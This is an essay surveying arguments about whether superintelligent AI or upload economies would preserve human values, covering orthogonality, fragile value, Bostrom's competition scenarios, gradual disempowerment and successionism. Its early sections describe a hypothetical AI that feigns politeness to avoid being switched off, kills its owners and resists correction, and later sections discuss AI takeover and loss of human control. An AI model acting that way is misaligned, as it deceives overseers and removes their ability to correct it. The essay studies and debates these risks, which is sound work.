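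Suppose a stationery company puts a very capable machine in charge of a factory, and the machine wants there to be as many paperclips as possible, now and in the future. At first it is polite and reliable, because its owners would switch it off if it frightened them. It also studies physics, though it has no curiosity. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who can see why electromagnetism would lead to more paperclips has found a better plan for making them, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find that plan too and do science "for now". On this argument, the machine would not examine paperclips all day and fall behind machines that enjoy learning.

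Learning so much would not lead the machine to give up paperclips. Yudkowsky compares the machine to Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the murders. The machine can likewise foresee that caring about people instead would lead to fewer paperclips.

Better physics makes better industry possible. The machine designs new alloys, cheaper power and factories that build other factories, and the company becomes the richest in history. The machine may have made very few paperclips by this point, because over billions of years it would make more by first putting most of its steel into factories.

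Bostrom expects that a superintelligence without rivals would build von Neumann probes, spacecraft that repair and copy themselves. Since each probe can build more, launching one that works would be roughly enough to settle a large part of the observable universe. The settlements would spread outwards in a sphere, at some fraction of the speed of light, until the expansion of the universe put the remaining galaxies out of reach. Even a machine whose goals concerned only its home planet would have reasons to do this, since it could use distant matter to build defences and computers. A machine whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips might do it too, to keep checking that it had really made 32.

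Astronomers watching this from another galaxy would see a civilisation master physics, organise its industry and settle one star after another. They might admire it until it stopped building ships and began turning planets into paperclips. Until then, they would have seen much the same things if the machine had been gathering resources for human descendants. But the machine could have killed the company's founders before the first launch, since, as Bostrom notes, humans are potential threats to it and are also made of useful material.

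Bostrom allows that some powerful minds might not behave like this. An agent's rivals might already have taken the nearby stars, and an agent that expected no use for a technology might never develop it. Intelligence isn't always worth the resources it uses either. The larva of a sea squirt, for example, digests part of its own brain once it has fixed itself to a rock. Bostrom also points out that what counts as better technology depends on what one wants. Mechanical looms were no improvement for handloom weavers, and the paperclip maker would have superb metallurgy but no reason to improve dentistry once its owners were gone.

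### Fragile value

So far, this shows that achievements can exist without human values. It doesn't show that the result would be worthless, since a mind with strange goals might still create something wonderful. Yudkowsky rejects that possibility in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human morals in detail, together with the standards by which people revise them. In his view, the last column of the earlier table depends on the one before it.

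Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. A mind with nearly every human value but no desire for variety might find the best possible experience and repeat it until the end of time. In a second example, the mind knows which feelings people enjoy but not that these feelings should be about something real. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. In a third, the mind makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether this last case is possible.

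If the worth of a future were the sum of ten equal parts, losing one part would reduce it by a tenth. If it were the product of the ten, reducing any one of them to zero would reduce the whole to zero. Yudkowsky thinks that several human values, though not all, work like the second case, so a machine could share most of our values and still create a future that we would consider worthless.

For a mind that only wants results, variety is useful only while it is looking for the best option, which weakens the obvious objection that any intelligent being would get bored. Someone who spends a month in a new town and cares only about eating well should try several restaurants in the first week, then eat at the best one every night. Most people would still try somewhere new in the fourth week, because evolution gave us a liking for novelty itself. Yudkowsky expects most possible goal-seeking minds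 to keep going back to the same restaurant.

Yudkowsky also considers a more generous objection, from someone who can easily imagine a galaxy of creatures quite unlike humans, all finding great interest in their own goals, and who is happy to let them have the galaxy. Yudkowsky says he would also welcome strange beings with pleasures he could never understand, and in his view "that's what the Future looks like if things go right". But the objector has imagined aliens who are conscious, enjoy their lives, discover things and don't do the same thing forever. These traits reflect human preferences, which are so familiar that they don't seem like preferences. A paperclip maker does not have these preferences and would have no reason to create anybody who did.

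Yudkowsky sums this up by saying that valuable things appear because something that values them acts to create them. This is false as a general rule, since natural selection valued nothing yet produced creatures who fall in love and tell jokes. He acknowledges this elsewhere in the essay, crediting the "morally miraculous stupidity of evolution". Evolution could not plan, so planning had to come from animals that cared about things, whereas a superintelligence can plan for itself. His claim therefore depends on whether capable minds with no interest in joy would still produce it as a by-product, as evolution did.

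### The case in 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought these arguments to a wide audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Orthogonality*, a page on the book's website, which gives longer answers to objections, replaces the paperclips with tiny titanium cubes. Someone who had to sell cubes to feed a family would keep going even though cubes are boring, and so would a machine whose actions depend directly on how many cubes they produce. The machine could even predict exactly which jokes people would find funny without ever caring about humour.

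In *Losing the Future*, on the same site, they describe how they fear the night sky could look in ten thousand years. Across a region ten thousand light years in radius, machines have enclosed every star to harvest its energy, "and nobody and nothing is happy about this". They guess that efficient thought does not require consciousness, just as the chess computer Deep Blue did not need to feel pleasure or pain to play well. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* explains that their fictional AI, Sable, likewise pursues knowledge and skill without taking any joy in them.

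Yudkowsky and Soares have also changed how they use the boredom example. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they repeat it but say they do not find it plausible. Engineers who could give a machine every human value except a love of novelty could almost certainly stop it from acting until they had finished. The engineers also would not have to list the values, because they could in principle build a machine that tried to do what people meant. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is far beyond present methods, but the possibility answers the complaint that they demand an impossibly perfect list.

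Yudkowsky and Soares are now more worried about machines that care about us slightly, in the wrong way. A machine that valued conservation might alter humanity before preserving it, just as humans who love nature might still get rid of the parasites. A machine that used a billionth of its resources on "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world. It might also hold people to the morals of the 2020s for ever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

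In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Soares uses a parable to address the hope that a machine's goals will at least be complicated. An engineer takes comfort in this hope just before a new superintelligence burns everyone for fuel. The machine then fills galaxies with puppet shows that have no audience but satisfy drives it picked up in training. The shows are extremely complex, since no two puppets ever say the same thing.

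### Which goals are likely

Critics complain that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible, then use it as a claim about what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a "switcheroo" and suggests that it may have led people to prioritize AI risk too highly. The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar point in a 2016 exchange with Yudkowsky. He agreed that AI would not be automatically nice and that a paperclip-making AI would want our atoms, but he thought this "a flimsy reason to worry", because no species is automatically nice. The argument works only if AI has a real chance of being dangerously nasty. Caplan found that plausible, but only because he expected many governments to build nasty AI on purpose. Yudkowsky replied that only probabilities matter, which concedes that the orthogonality thesis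 cannot settle the question by itself.

One of Caplan's readers gave a reason to think AI differs from other creatures that are not automatically nice. Humans depend on one another, so they have to be reasonably pleasant, at least to members of their own group. A superintelligence that did not depend on us would not have to be pleasant to us.

Some of Yudkowsky's allies try to estimate how likely a superintelligence is to have bad goals by counting the goals it could have. *The problem* (2025), an introduction to AI risk, argues that most of these goals would be very bad for us, so not knowing which ones it will have is no reason for optimism. But we can't infer much about which goals we will get from how many are possible. For example, most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most pages in a library are readable because people wrote them.

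MIRI, which published the introduction, replies that nobody writes an AI the way people write books. Engineers design a training process that produces a system they do not understand. MIRI's *The Problem* compares this with natural selection, which effectively optimized for one simple goal, the spread of genes, but produced people who care about many other things. A taste for sugar and fat once led people to nourishing food, but when they learned to manufacture food, it led them to invent junk food. MIRI expects training to give machines similar proxies, which will lead them away from the intended goals once they have more power. It also argues that any machine able to complete long and difficult projects must pursue its aims stubbornly, so it would resist correction. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

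The junk food example may show less than MIRI needs. Ice cream is an odd thing for evolution to have given us a taste for, but it is not very far from ripe fruit. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also points to a difference between evolution and AI training in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. Natural selection could not have made our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of a gene. Present AI systems learn what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" very early, which makes these concepts more likely to shape what they want. Carlsmith accepts that a machine may understand a concept without caring about it, so his point concerns only the odds, but it weakens the comparison on which MIRI's confidence largely rests. Lawfare's review of the 2025 book also calls its main thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard it is to align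 an AI with human aims.

### Whether goals survive intelligence

Real minds may not keep their predictions separate from their scores. Heylighen claimed that a mind without values could not think at all. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker could exist and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality, but argues that we shouldn't expect a mind to keep such a petty goal while it grows vastly more intelligent.

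A paperclip is a human idea, a bent wire of roughly a certain size. A machine that came to understand the world through some deeper physics would have to keep translating this idea into its new concepts. The essay argues that rivals who simply wanted more intelligence would not have to make this effort. Human motives also seem to grow as minds do. People descend from apes who competed for food and mates, yet an urge to explore the next valley has led them to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and a desire for status has contributed to rockets and abstract mathematics.

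Yudkowsky would reply to the first point that a paperclip maker can pursue intelligence "for now" as well as anyone else. The essay accepts this but argues that the arrangement probably wouldn't last under competition. However, there might be no competition left if the machine had already defeated every rival. The essay calls this the strongest objection to its view, and answers that even an unchallenged ruler would have to repair itself, control its descendants and watch for new threats. These tasks require intelligence, but not obviously a new goal. The human examples are not decisive either, because people have never been able to inspect their motives and protect them from change, as Gandhi does in the thought experiment when he refuses the pill.

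Even if the essay is right, achievements would be poor evidence that human values had survived. The essay predicts that minds will converge on intelligence itself, but acknowledges that this would not make them love humans. Their civilisation would use each star to gain the capacity to use more stars, which is uncomfortably close to the computers without programs in Yudkowsky's 1997 design. The essay is more hopeful, suggesting that richer understanding might bring beauty and new values of its own.

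Perhaps only some goals can survive in a very intelligent mind. Yudkowsky reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives this a significant probability, though Christiano does not think it most likely. Even if true, it would not necessarily be good news, because the goals that cannot survive might include the friendly ones.

### How much a changed future would lose

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson objects that the 2025 book's argument would also apply to our own descendants. Culture and natural selection will change them in ways that we can't predict. If unpredictable change almost always destroys value, their lives will be joyless too, and they will kill anyone weaker than themselves. Hanson finds this conclusion absurd. He suspects that joy is common among minds, that a mind's training gives some evidence of what it will want later, and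 that people may have a long time to watch how AI behaves and reward it accordingly.

A commenter replied that most ways of banging iron together don't produce a working engine, but this doesn't mean that every change to an engine will break it. Skilled engineers can improve a design that random changes would ruin. Similarly, the commenter argued, people who love fun can deliberately create others who love fun, and value will survive through them.

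The reply works only if somebody guides the changes, and for most of history nobody did. The values of Bronze Age farmers turned into ours through migrations, wars, new religions and a lot of chance. We don't think this made the world worthless, and many of the farmers might not have thought so either. A defender of fragility can answer that every generation began with nearly the same kind of brain. Bostrom illustrates this with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem to have been completely different people but whose minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. If shared biology is what kept changing human values worthwhile, we can learn little from human history about minds that lack it. But Hanson thinks that culture strongly influences what people want, and that humans are about as pliable as AI.

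Carlsmith suggests that the disagreement is partly one of temperament. In an essay on what he calls "deep atheism", he describes Yudkowsky as someone who stopped trusting God and then extended the same mistrust to nature and to intelligence itself. Carlsmith thinks this combines two ideas. The first is that an honest thinker must admit that reality could be terrible, which is hard to deny. The second is that some particular thing, such as a mind without human values, deserves very little trust, which is a claim about the world that needs its own evidence.

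Yudkowsky sounds less certain than he used to. In 2009 he thought that a future cut off from human morals would "with very high probability" be dull and pointless. In 2025 he and Soares gave a superintelligence a significantly less than 50% chance of caring about consciousness and a still lower chance of caring about happy experiences, but added that neither outcome would shock them.

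## The view that competition can keep the achievements and lose the people

Human values could also disappear from a world that began with only people and copies of people, without any single mind that had a strange goal like the paperclip maker's. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) supposes that minds go on copying themselves, improving and competing for a very long time, with no sudden catastrophe. They might build a magnificent civilisation and, while competing, give up everything that made it worth building. Nobody would intend this, and each step would make sense to whoever took it.

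Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that we can trust evolution to keep producing better things because it has done so until now. He describes two scenarios in which evolution continues to produce more intelligence and more intricate organisation, but the outcome is still bad. He does not say that either will happen.

### The outsourcers and the drudges

The first story, "The Mindless Outsourcers", begins when some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Researchers gradually learn to isolate single faculties of an uploaded mind, such as arithmetic or language, and connect them to faculties from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard earn more because they are easier to connect, which pushes everyone towards standard parts.

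The uploads then start to outsource their mental functions. An upload that does its accounts once a month has little reason to maintain its own arithmetic module when it can rent a better one by the minute. Next it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually it lets a certified "executive-module" scan its goals and run its life. Some uploads prefer to do things for themselves, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out. In the end, modules trade with other modules, and perhaps no collection of them makes up a person.

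The story assumes that minds are more valuable when split into separate modules. Bostrom concedes that they may not be, since a mathematics module might work well only with the language module that fits it. Similarly, economists explain that companies keep permanent staff because finding, briefing and checking an outsider for every task costs money. If the equivalent costs for modules stay high, the most efficient worker might be a whole mind much like ours. Bostrom answers that human minds may be the best design only for something made of neurons. Software can copy a module at will and send far more information between two brains than speech can, so the best design may be nothing like a person. He claims only that nobody has good reason to rule this out.

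Bostrom explains why this would be a loss by comparing the modules with familiar things. A company is complicated and in some ways clever, but if it does nobody any good we close it without remorse, because we don't think it feels anything beyond what the people in it feel. We also don't think a surgeon harms anyone by removing a small piece of brain that causes epilepsy, if the rest then works better. A world made up entirely of such things could be far richer than ours and still be what Bostrom calls "an uninhabited society". In his later book *Superintelligence* he described it as a Disneyland with no children. He fears a world with no conscious beings in it. He doesn't mind if silicon replaces flesh, since conscious machines would be good inhabitants.

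A civilisation without consciousness might still keep human values for a while. If the machines in charge wanted what people want, they could work out that happy lives are worth having and create some. In the story, the executive modules start with a list of their clients' goals, but nothing protects that list. A module that spent its client's money on creating happy lives would have less to invest than one that kept postponing the spending, and after enough rounds of investment, the modules that postponed would own most of the wealth.

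In the second story, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are still conscious, so the story doesn't depend on the hard question of which software has experiences. People enjoy jokes, love, games, dancing, food and friendship for their own sake because these tastes once helped their ancestors. In another kind of economy, the fittest worker may be one who never wants a break. Bostrom imagines endless drudgery aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". The workers resemble Yudkowsky's mind without boredom, except that they are produced by a labour market rather than a programmer's mistake.

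### Why selection might turn against us

Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would spend their free time donating sperm or eggs. Hardly anyone does, because we evolved a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which were enough to produce large families before contraception existed. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium. He expects that if technology stood still for long enough, people would evolve a direct wish for offspring or an instinctive dislike of birth control. Cultural selection could have a similar effect sooner. Women among the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control, have nine children on average, while supporters of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement have none and can maintain their numbers only by recruiting.

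Average income has risen for two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population. Population growth is limited because people don't want as many children as they could have and because a child takes about fifteen years to grow up. The economist Thomas Malthus expected workers to have more surviving children whenever their wages rose, until the larger population brought wages down again. On Bostrom's account, these two limits are why Malthus was wrong about the past two hundred years, and uploading would remove both. A copy of an upload is an adult with all of the original's skills from the start, so an upload population could double in days or less.

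Suppose a thousand uploads each earn a million dollars a year. Their economy doubles every four weeks, hundreds of times faster than the world economy does now, but their numbers double every week, so their average income falls.

| Week | Yearly output | Uploads | Yearly income per upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 4 | $2 billion | 16,000 | $125,000 |
| 8 | $4 billion | 256,000 | $15,625 |
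| 12 | $8 billion | 4,096,000 | $1,953 |
| 16 | $16 billion | 65,536,000 | $244 |

If the hardware and electricity for one upload cost $250 a year, the millionaires fall to subsistence in about four months, even as the economy grows faster than ever before. After that, the population can grow only as fast as the economy, and everyone stays poor. A government that promised each new copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt.

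Settling space would only postpone the problem. Bostrom points out that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light gains territory at a rate that grows with the square of time, whereas unchecked copying is exponential. Between the hundredth and two-hundredth years of expansion, the civilisation's volume would grow by a factor of eight, while a population that doubled only once a year would grow by a factor of about 10^30.

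Most uploads might find this distasteful and refuse to take part, but that would not be enough to prevent it. Suppose one upload in a million is willing to give up its leisure, and its line leaves 10% more copies per generation than the others. Its descendants will be as numerous as everyone else's after about 145 generations, which is less than three years if there is a new generation every week. Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that some people alive today would make that choice.

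### Hanson's happier workers

Bostrom refers his readers to Robin Hanson for the economics of uploading, which Hanson has written about since 1994. Hanson agrees that wages would fall to about the cost of keeping an upload running, but he likes the result much better than Bostrom does. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), most uploads, or "ems", are copies of a few hundred unusually productive people. They work for most of their waking hours, but they don't go hungry or fall ill, and a beautiful simulated house costs almost nothing. They have human brains, so they fall in love, gossip and tell jokes, and many of them take pride in their work. Hanson notes that most people who have ever lived were poor by our standards and still thought their lives worth living. A very large number of such lives might add up to a great deal of good.

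Hanson and Bostrom disagree less than it seems, because Hanson assumes that engineers can copy a brain long before they understand it well enough to separate its abilities. Until then, an employer who wants a good accountant must also take the accountant's sense of humour. The outsourcing Bostrom describes starts when employers can buy the arithmetic ability separately. Hanson could therefore be right about the first years of an upload economy and Bostrom about what follows. Even in those first years, society would mostly reflect the values of a few hundred diligent people and have little room for anyone who cared more about leisure than work.

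### Art and play as signals

Competition may preserve more of what we value than this view suggests, since it has already produced dancing. Our ancestors told stories and decorated themselves even when life was hard, so comfort can't fully explain such behaviour. Bostrom considers the theory that it is a costly signal, a display that shows a hidden quality because only those with that quality can produce it. Only a healthy peacock can survive with an enormous tail, so peahens have evolved to find the tail attractive. A witty poem may show a quick mind in the same way, and Bostrom quotes a scholar who counts landing people on the Moon as a prestige contest between nations. If future minds also need to impress one another, they may have to keep some kind of play, and perhaps even consciousness.

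Bostrom gives several reasons not to count on signalling to preserve the things we enjoy. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads don't need to reproduce. Uploads may also have easier ways to prove their worth. Banks already prefer to judge a borrower's wealth by bank statements rather than a Rolex, and if an auditor could inspect a mind directly, there would be no point in writing a sonnet to show intelligence. Many extravagant signals also aren't worth having. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, on the Pacific coast of North America, rival chiefs competed by publicly destroying great quantities of their own wealth, and young men prove their courage in gang fights. Bostrom wonders whether future signals would be more like a nightingale's song or a toad's croak, since signalling might preserve extravagance without preserving anything we would enjoy.

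In his keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that human values came from Malthusian competition, which also produced all the other complexity of life, and are not arbitrary, as many discussions treat them. If so, scarcity and rivalry helped to create kindness and can't be simply hostile to it. This is a fair reply to the view that competition always destroys value, but it is less reassuring about competition between unequal parties, such as people and hens. Competing AIs might become as loyal to one another as people are, while caring as little about people as people do about hens.

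### Compete now, enjoy later

Competition might also stop affecting values. People who think about life after a singularity usually expect this to happen in one of two ways. In one, a single AI improves itself so quickly that no rivals remain, and it keeps its original goals forever. In the other, many AIs compete, but each learns to design successors that share its values exactly, so the initial mix of values becomes permanent. The third possibility is that competition continues and values keep changing, partly at random and partly because some values help those who hold them to win.

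The case for expecting competition and values to separate, or "decouple", is that a mind can postpone what it values in order to compete. A mind that loves music can see that playing the violin now would put it behind one that loves work. It can instead do everything the workaholic does for a thousand years, then use what it has earned to build concert halls. An ambitious student does much the same before an exam. If every sensible mind behaves this way, they all compete equally well, and selection doesn't favor some values over others.

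After a thousand years of self-improvement, however, the mind that enjoys the gains may no longer care for music. To prevent this, each version has to check that the next one shares its values, which takes time. People also make sacrifices to protect their values. Some give money to charity while they are young because they fear they will be less generous later, and some religious believers avoid books that might weaken their faith. A mind that is happy for any successor to have power, whatever that successor wants, can skip the checks. It can also send out copies without worrying that they will rebel. Few countries have influenced the world more than Britain, even though its American colonies rebelled.

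How much this matters depends on whether the delay recurs. Suppose two AIs each double their wealth with every 52 weeks of growth, but the careful one stops for a week each year to check its successor. After 52 years, it has missed one doubling and has half as much as its rival. After 520 years, it has about a thousandth as much. If it could instead solve the problem permanently by stopping for one year at the beginning, it would have half as much as its rival after both 52 and 520 years.

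Optimists think the second case is more likely. They expect minds that are taking stars apart for energy to have finished the theory of how to pass on goals, and to need only a trivial share of their resources to apply it. Bostrom mentions that an upload could give a trusted copy of itself the power to reverse any change that its earlier self would have rejected. Pessimists reply that the problem gets harder as the minds become more capable. A superintelligence could easily check a mind like ours, but it has to check a successor cleverer than itself and perhaps built on new principles. Present AI systems don't understand their own workings well enough to do this. The answer may also vary from place to place. Those who rush will get most of any unclaimed stars or unexplored designs nearby, but caution is less of a disadvantage where everything already has an owner.

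If competition keeps shaping values, it also works against the paperclip maker, because a mind that insists that all its descendants love paperclips is at the same disadvantage as one that insists they love music. A single pointless goal would then be less likely to dominate the future. But a machine that tried to grow as fast as possible while staying devoted to human welfare would have the same disadvantage, so a plan that relies on friendly AIs outgrowing the others would probably fail.

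The winners might be what Carlsmith calls locusts, minds that care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as they can. How much they would take depends on whether others can keep them out. A reader of his talk on whether good values can compete guesses there is an 80% chance that defenders will have the advantage in space. In that case, a settled galaxy could hold off the locusts, and the reader estimates that doing nothing about them in advance would lose about 20% of the value of the future. The figure is a guess, but a faster-growing rival that can't seize what others already have would get only the resources nobody has claimed.

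### The case for a singleton

Bostrom distinguishes two ways of losing to such rivals. Eudaemonic agents, his term for the minds that still have worthwhile lives, might run out of resources and die. Or they might survive forever in the same numbers while their share of the world shrinks towards nothing. He regards the second outcome as a disaster too, because the matter and sunlight that the rivals consumed could have supported many more good lives.

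Stopping ruthless minds from ever arising would require more than checking copies of software for errors, although such checks can practically eliminate random mutation. New kinds of mind can also come from learning, growing up, or combining modules that were harmless separately. Preventing all of that would require a society in which nobody could try anything new. Ruthless people also already exist, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to make them disappear.

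Bostrom therefore prefers to change what succeeds. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that stay whole, which would make the hobbyists the fittest. It wouldn't have to get rid of mindless workers, which could be as useful as any other machinery. An economist might say that people who value such lives will pay for them without any subsidy. Bostrom answers that the more productive minds might use their wealth to rob the others or to buy favourable laws, and that the hobbyists' own tastes could change over time. Relying on voluntary payments also creates a free-rider problem. A million people may each want happy beings to exist in the far future, but each knows that one contribution makes no difference, so nobody contributes.

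A country can't solve this alone. If it taxes efficient ways of working and its neighbours don't, it falls behind, and the selection it abolished at home starts again between countries. It might even give up its festivals in advance because it expects to lose. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, which has no outside rivals, could stay inefficient indefinitely. If it spread to other stars, it could give each group of settlers a built-in desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on to their descendants.

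He stresses that a singleton could be a light framework with room for many ways of life. He is only describing what would be needed if the default course is bad, and nobody knows whether it is. He also admits that a singleton reduces one risk but increases another, because an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. The same built-in obedience would serve a tyrant too. Ministries, factions or parts of a single mind may also compete inside a singleton, and a regime that suppresses all such competition may decay. The most powerful societies today are not the ones that have tried hardest to keep their members' opinions fixed. Carlsmith reports that Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of wanting too much control over the values that steer the future. Carlsmith finds parts of this criticism implausible but thinks the discomfort behind it is real. A world government that decides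 which kinds of mind may flourish would have the kind of control Hanson objects to.

### When institutions stop needing people

Competition could displace people even without uploads. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) start from the present economy and assume only that AI becomes better and cheaper than people at almost everything. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them for work, ideas and obedience, and that as AI supplies these instead, institutions will have less reason to do what people want and people will have fewer ways to make them do it.

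Companies that replace their staff with AI outcompete those that don't, and then replace their managers too, so people lose both their wages and their part in decisions. AI systems also write more and more of what people read and become companions to more of them, so ideas can spread without appealing to any human author. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent citizens whose work it doesn't need. States funded by oil revenue are a partial precedent. Each change also makes the others harder to resist, since people with no income have little political influence, and a government that depends on AI profits is unlikely to restrict AI.

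This could happen even if every AI did exactly what its operator asked. Most operators will be companies and governments, and an AI perfectly loyal to a company helps it do whatever competition rewards. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They think the process could end in human extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of land and energy.

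David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, described the later stages to Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview. In his account, almost everything gets cheaper and better at first, and people may live in luxury for a long time while the machine economy keeps doubling. When something eventually runs short, perhaps land or power, a family living happily on its acre begins to look "criminally decadent", because the same sunlight could run millions of virtual beings who are more sympathetic, and perhaps morally better, than the family. Duvenaud believes that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. He puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%.

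*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of any meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, along with every realistic way of ever getting it back. A severe loss of influence that people could still reverse would not qualify. Permanently disempowered people might still be numerous and prosperous, and they might still hold formal authority, like a monarch who signs every law. They would be the well-kept dependants described at the beginning of this dispute, except that nobody would have decided to keep them.

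Other work from 2026 considers where the process might begin. The economist Roger Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, starts with the people who could work from home during the covid-19 pandemic. They received information through the internet, applied what they knew and sent new information back, and AI could in principle learn to do all of that. Electricity and rapid communication had created millions of such jobs, and Myerson thinks the educated middle class that filled them may have helped democracy to spread. AI could reverse this and leave fewer people directing larger organisations. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts in culture, where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It cites social media as the precedent and claims that recommendation algorithms have shifted elections and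 radicalised politics, though researchers still dispute the size of those effects.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs of disempowerment, meaning exchanges that could distort someone's picture of reality, replace their moral judgement, or take over an action that ought to express their own values. One group of users asked for complete romantic messages, sent them more or less word for word and came straight back for the next. Some users later regretted such messages and said things like "it wasn't me". Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, for unclear reasons, and users rated these conversations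 more favourably than average. The findings show how people might gladly hand over a decision, as the theory requires, though they don't show that humanity is losing control of anything. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people working with AI assistants could outcompete people working alone well before AI works by itself, and that if such teams express their members' values badly, the drift could start there.

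### Who would own the machines

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that AI may concentrate power but doesn't see how all humans could lose it. The commenter argues that companies run by AI would still have shareholders, who would spend the profits on whatever they liked, whether art or "happy lizards". The commenter asks how these shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by promising to feed people instead of building gold statues for AI gods. The commenter also complains that the paper lacks a concrete story in which every step is plausible and the machines end up in charge without anyone having seized power.

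Duvenaud answers with a historical analogy. He told Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and knew the early industrialists personally, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once owned everything became figureheads. He concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" in which people eventually stop collecting even a small rent. The analogy is also limited because the wealth the aristocrats missed went to other people, and there is no case yet in which all humans lost out together. One of the authors replied on LessWrong that rights for AI systems might make the difference, because machines that could own property would compete for it as well as help produce it.

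Even if the objection succeeds, only a few people's values would shape events, perhaps those of a few thousand shareholders, as under a permanent dictator. For everyone else, that future could be hard to distinguish from the one the paper describes.

Another common objection is that people with loyal AIs would ask them what was going wrong and what to do about it. One participant in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* replies with a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI that gives people what they want can't supply foresight they don't want. If someone prefers to avoid conflict, or not to question a cherished belief, an obedient AI will respect that preference even if it leads to disaster. A wiser AI could push its user to think harder, but then the AI is partly directing the user. Governments may also not allow citizens to have the most useful advisers. Duvenaud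 expects them to keep the most capable models for themselves, since a model that could organise an effective protest could also help organise a coup.

It might be enough if only some people took good advice. The same discussion quotes an argument from Paul Christiano about people who care less than their rivals about the distant future. If unaligned AI owns 1% of the world and invests all of it in long-term influence, while humans own 99% and invest a tenth of their share, the AI ends up with roughly 10% of the influence instead of 1%. This large loss happens only once, and the humans who do invest can keep pace from then on. People who ignore good advice would likewise lose influence mainly to people who take it. This works only if investments keep their value, which depends on property rights and so again raises the question about the shareholders.

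People also disagree about how much better engineering could help. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one participant argues that even if the technical work succeeded completely, nobody would know what to do with the result, and that ideas and institutions already shape the people who build AI, including their sense of who "we" are. Another replies that gradual disempowerment is exactly the sort of problem that corrigibility would solve. A corrigible AI helps people notice and correct its mistakes and doesn't resist when they do. If everybody's AI were corrigible, people would keep the means of restoring their influence, so their disempowerment wouldn't be permanent by the definition above. Both participants may be right, because corrigibility would let people make corrections but wouldn't make them want to.

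The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people hardly do anything in these scenarios, where feedback always makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In real history, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and change direction. He borrows an image from the history of weapons, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He expects the mere anticipation of superhuman AI to cause upheaval, perhaps before the machines do, and calls this a "social singularity".

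This is a good criticism of any version in which nobody notices. But Duvenaud expects resistance, and it makes him more pessimistic. He told Wiblin that states can tolerate protest today because most people have jobs to go to. If a third of the population had nothing else to do, he thinks a state that allowed protest on today's terms would collapse, so states would take away the freedom to protest. They would also no longer need to let people move around freely to get to work. Whether he or Jedlička is right depends on when people resist. Workers can stop an economy by striking while it still needs them, but they lose some of that power with each job AI takes over.

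Duvenaud also mentions a project to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much influence people are losing. It can't rely on output, living standards or the quality of services, because in his account all of these may keep improving for years after people stop making the decisions.

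## The view that a successor's achievements matter more than keeping human values

Successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place. *Alignment and succession: the ideology of successionism*, an essay that attacks the view, credits the name to the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Bostrom and Duvenaud both count a brilliant civilisation run without people as a loss, but successionists don't. A successionist can agree that a capable mind might want anything, and that competition might leave people with no say, and still deny that anything would have gone wrong.

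In October 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has no further role. Torres (2026) writes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace our species. Musk didn't quite say that, but he defined success by an achievement that a civilisation could reach with no people left in it.

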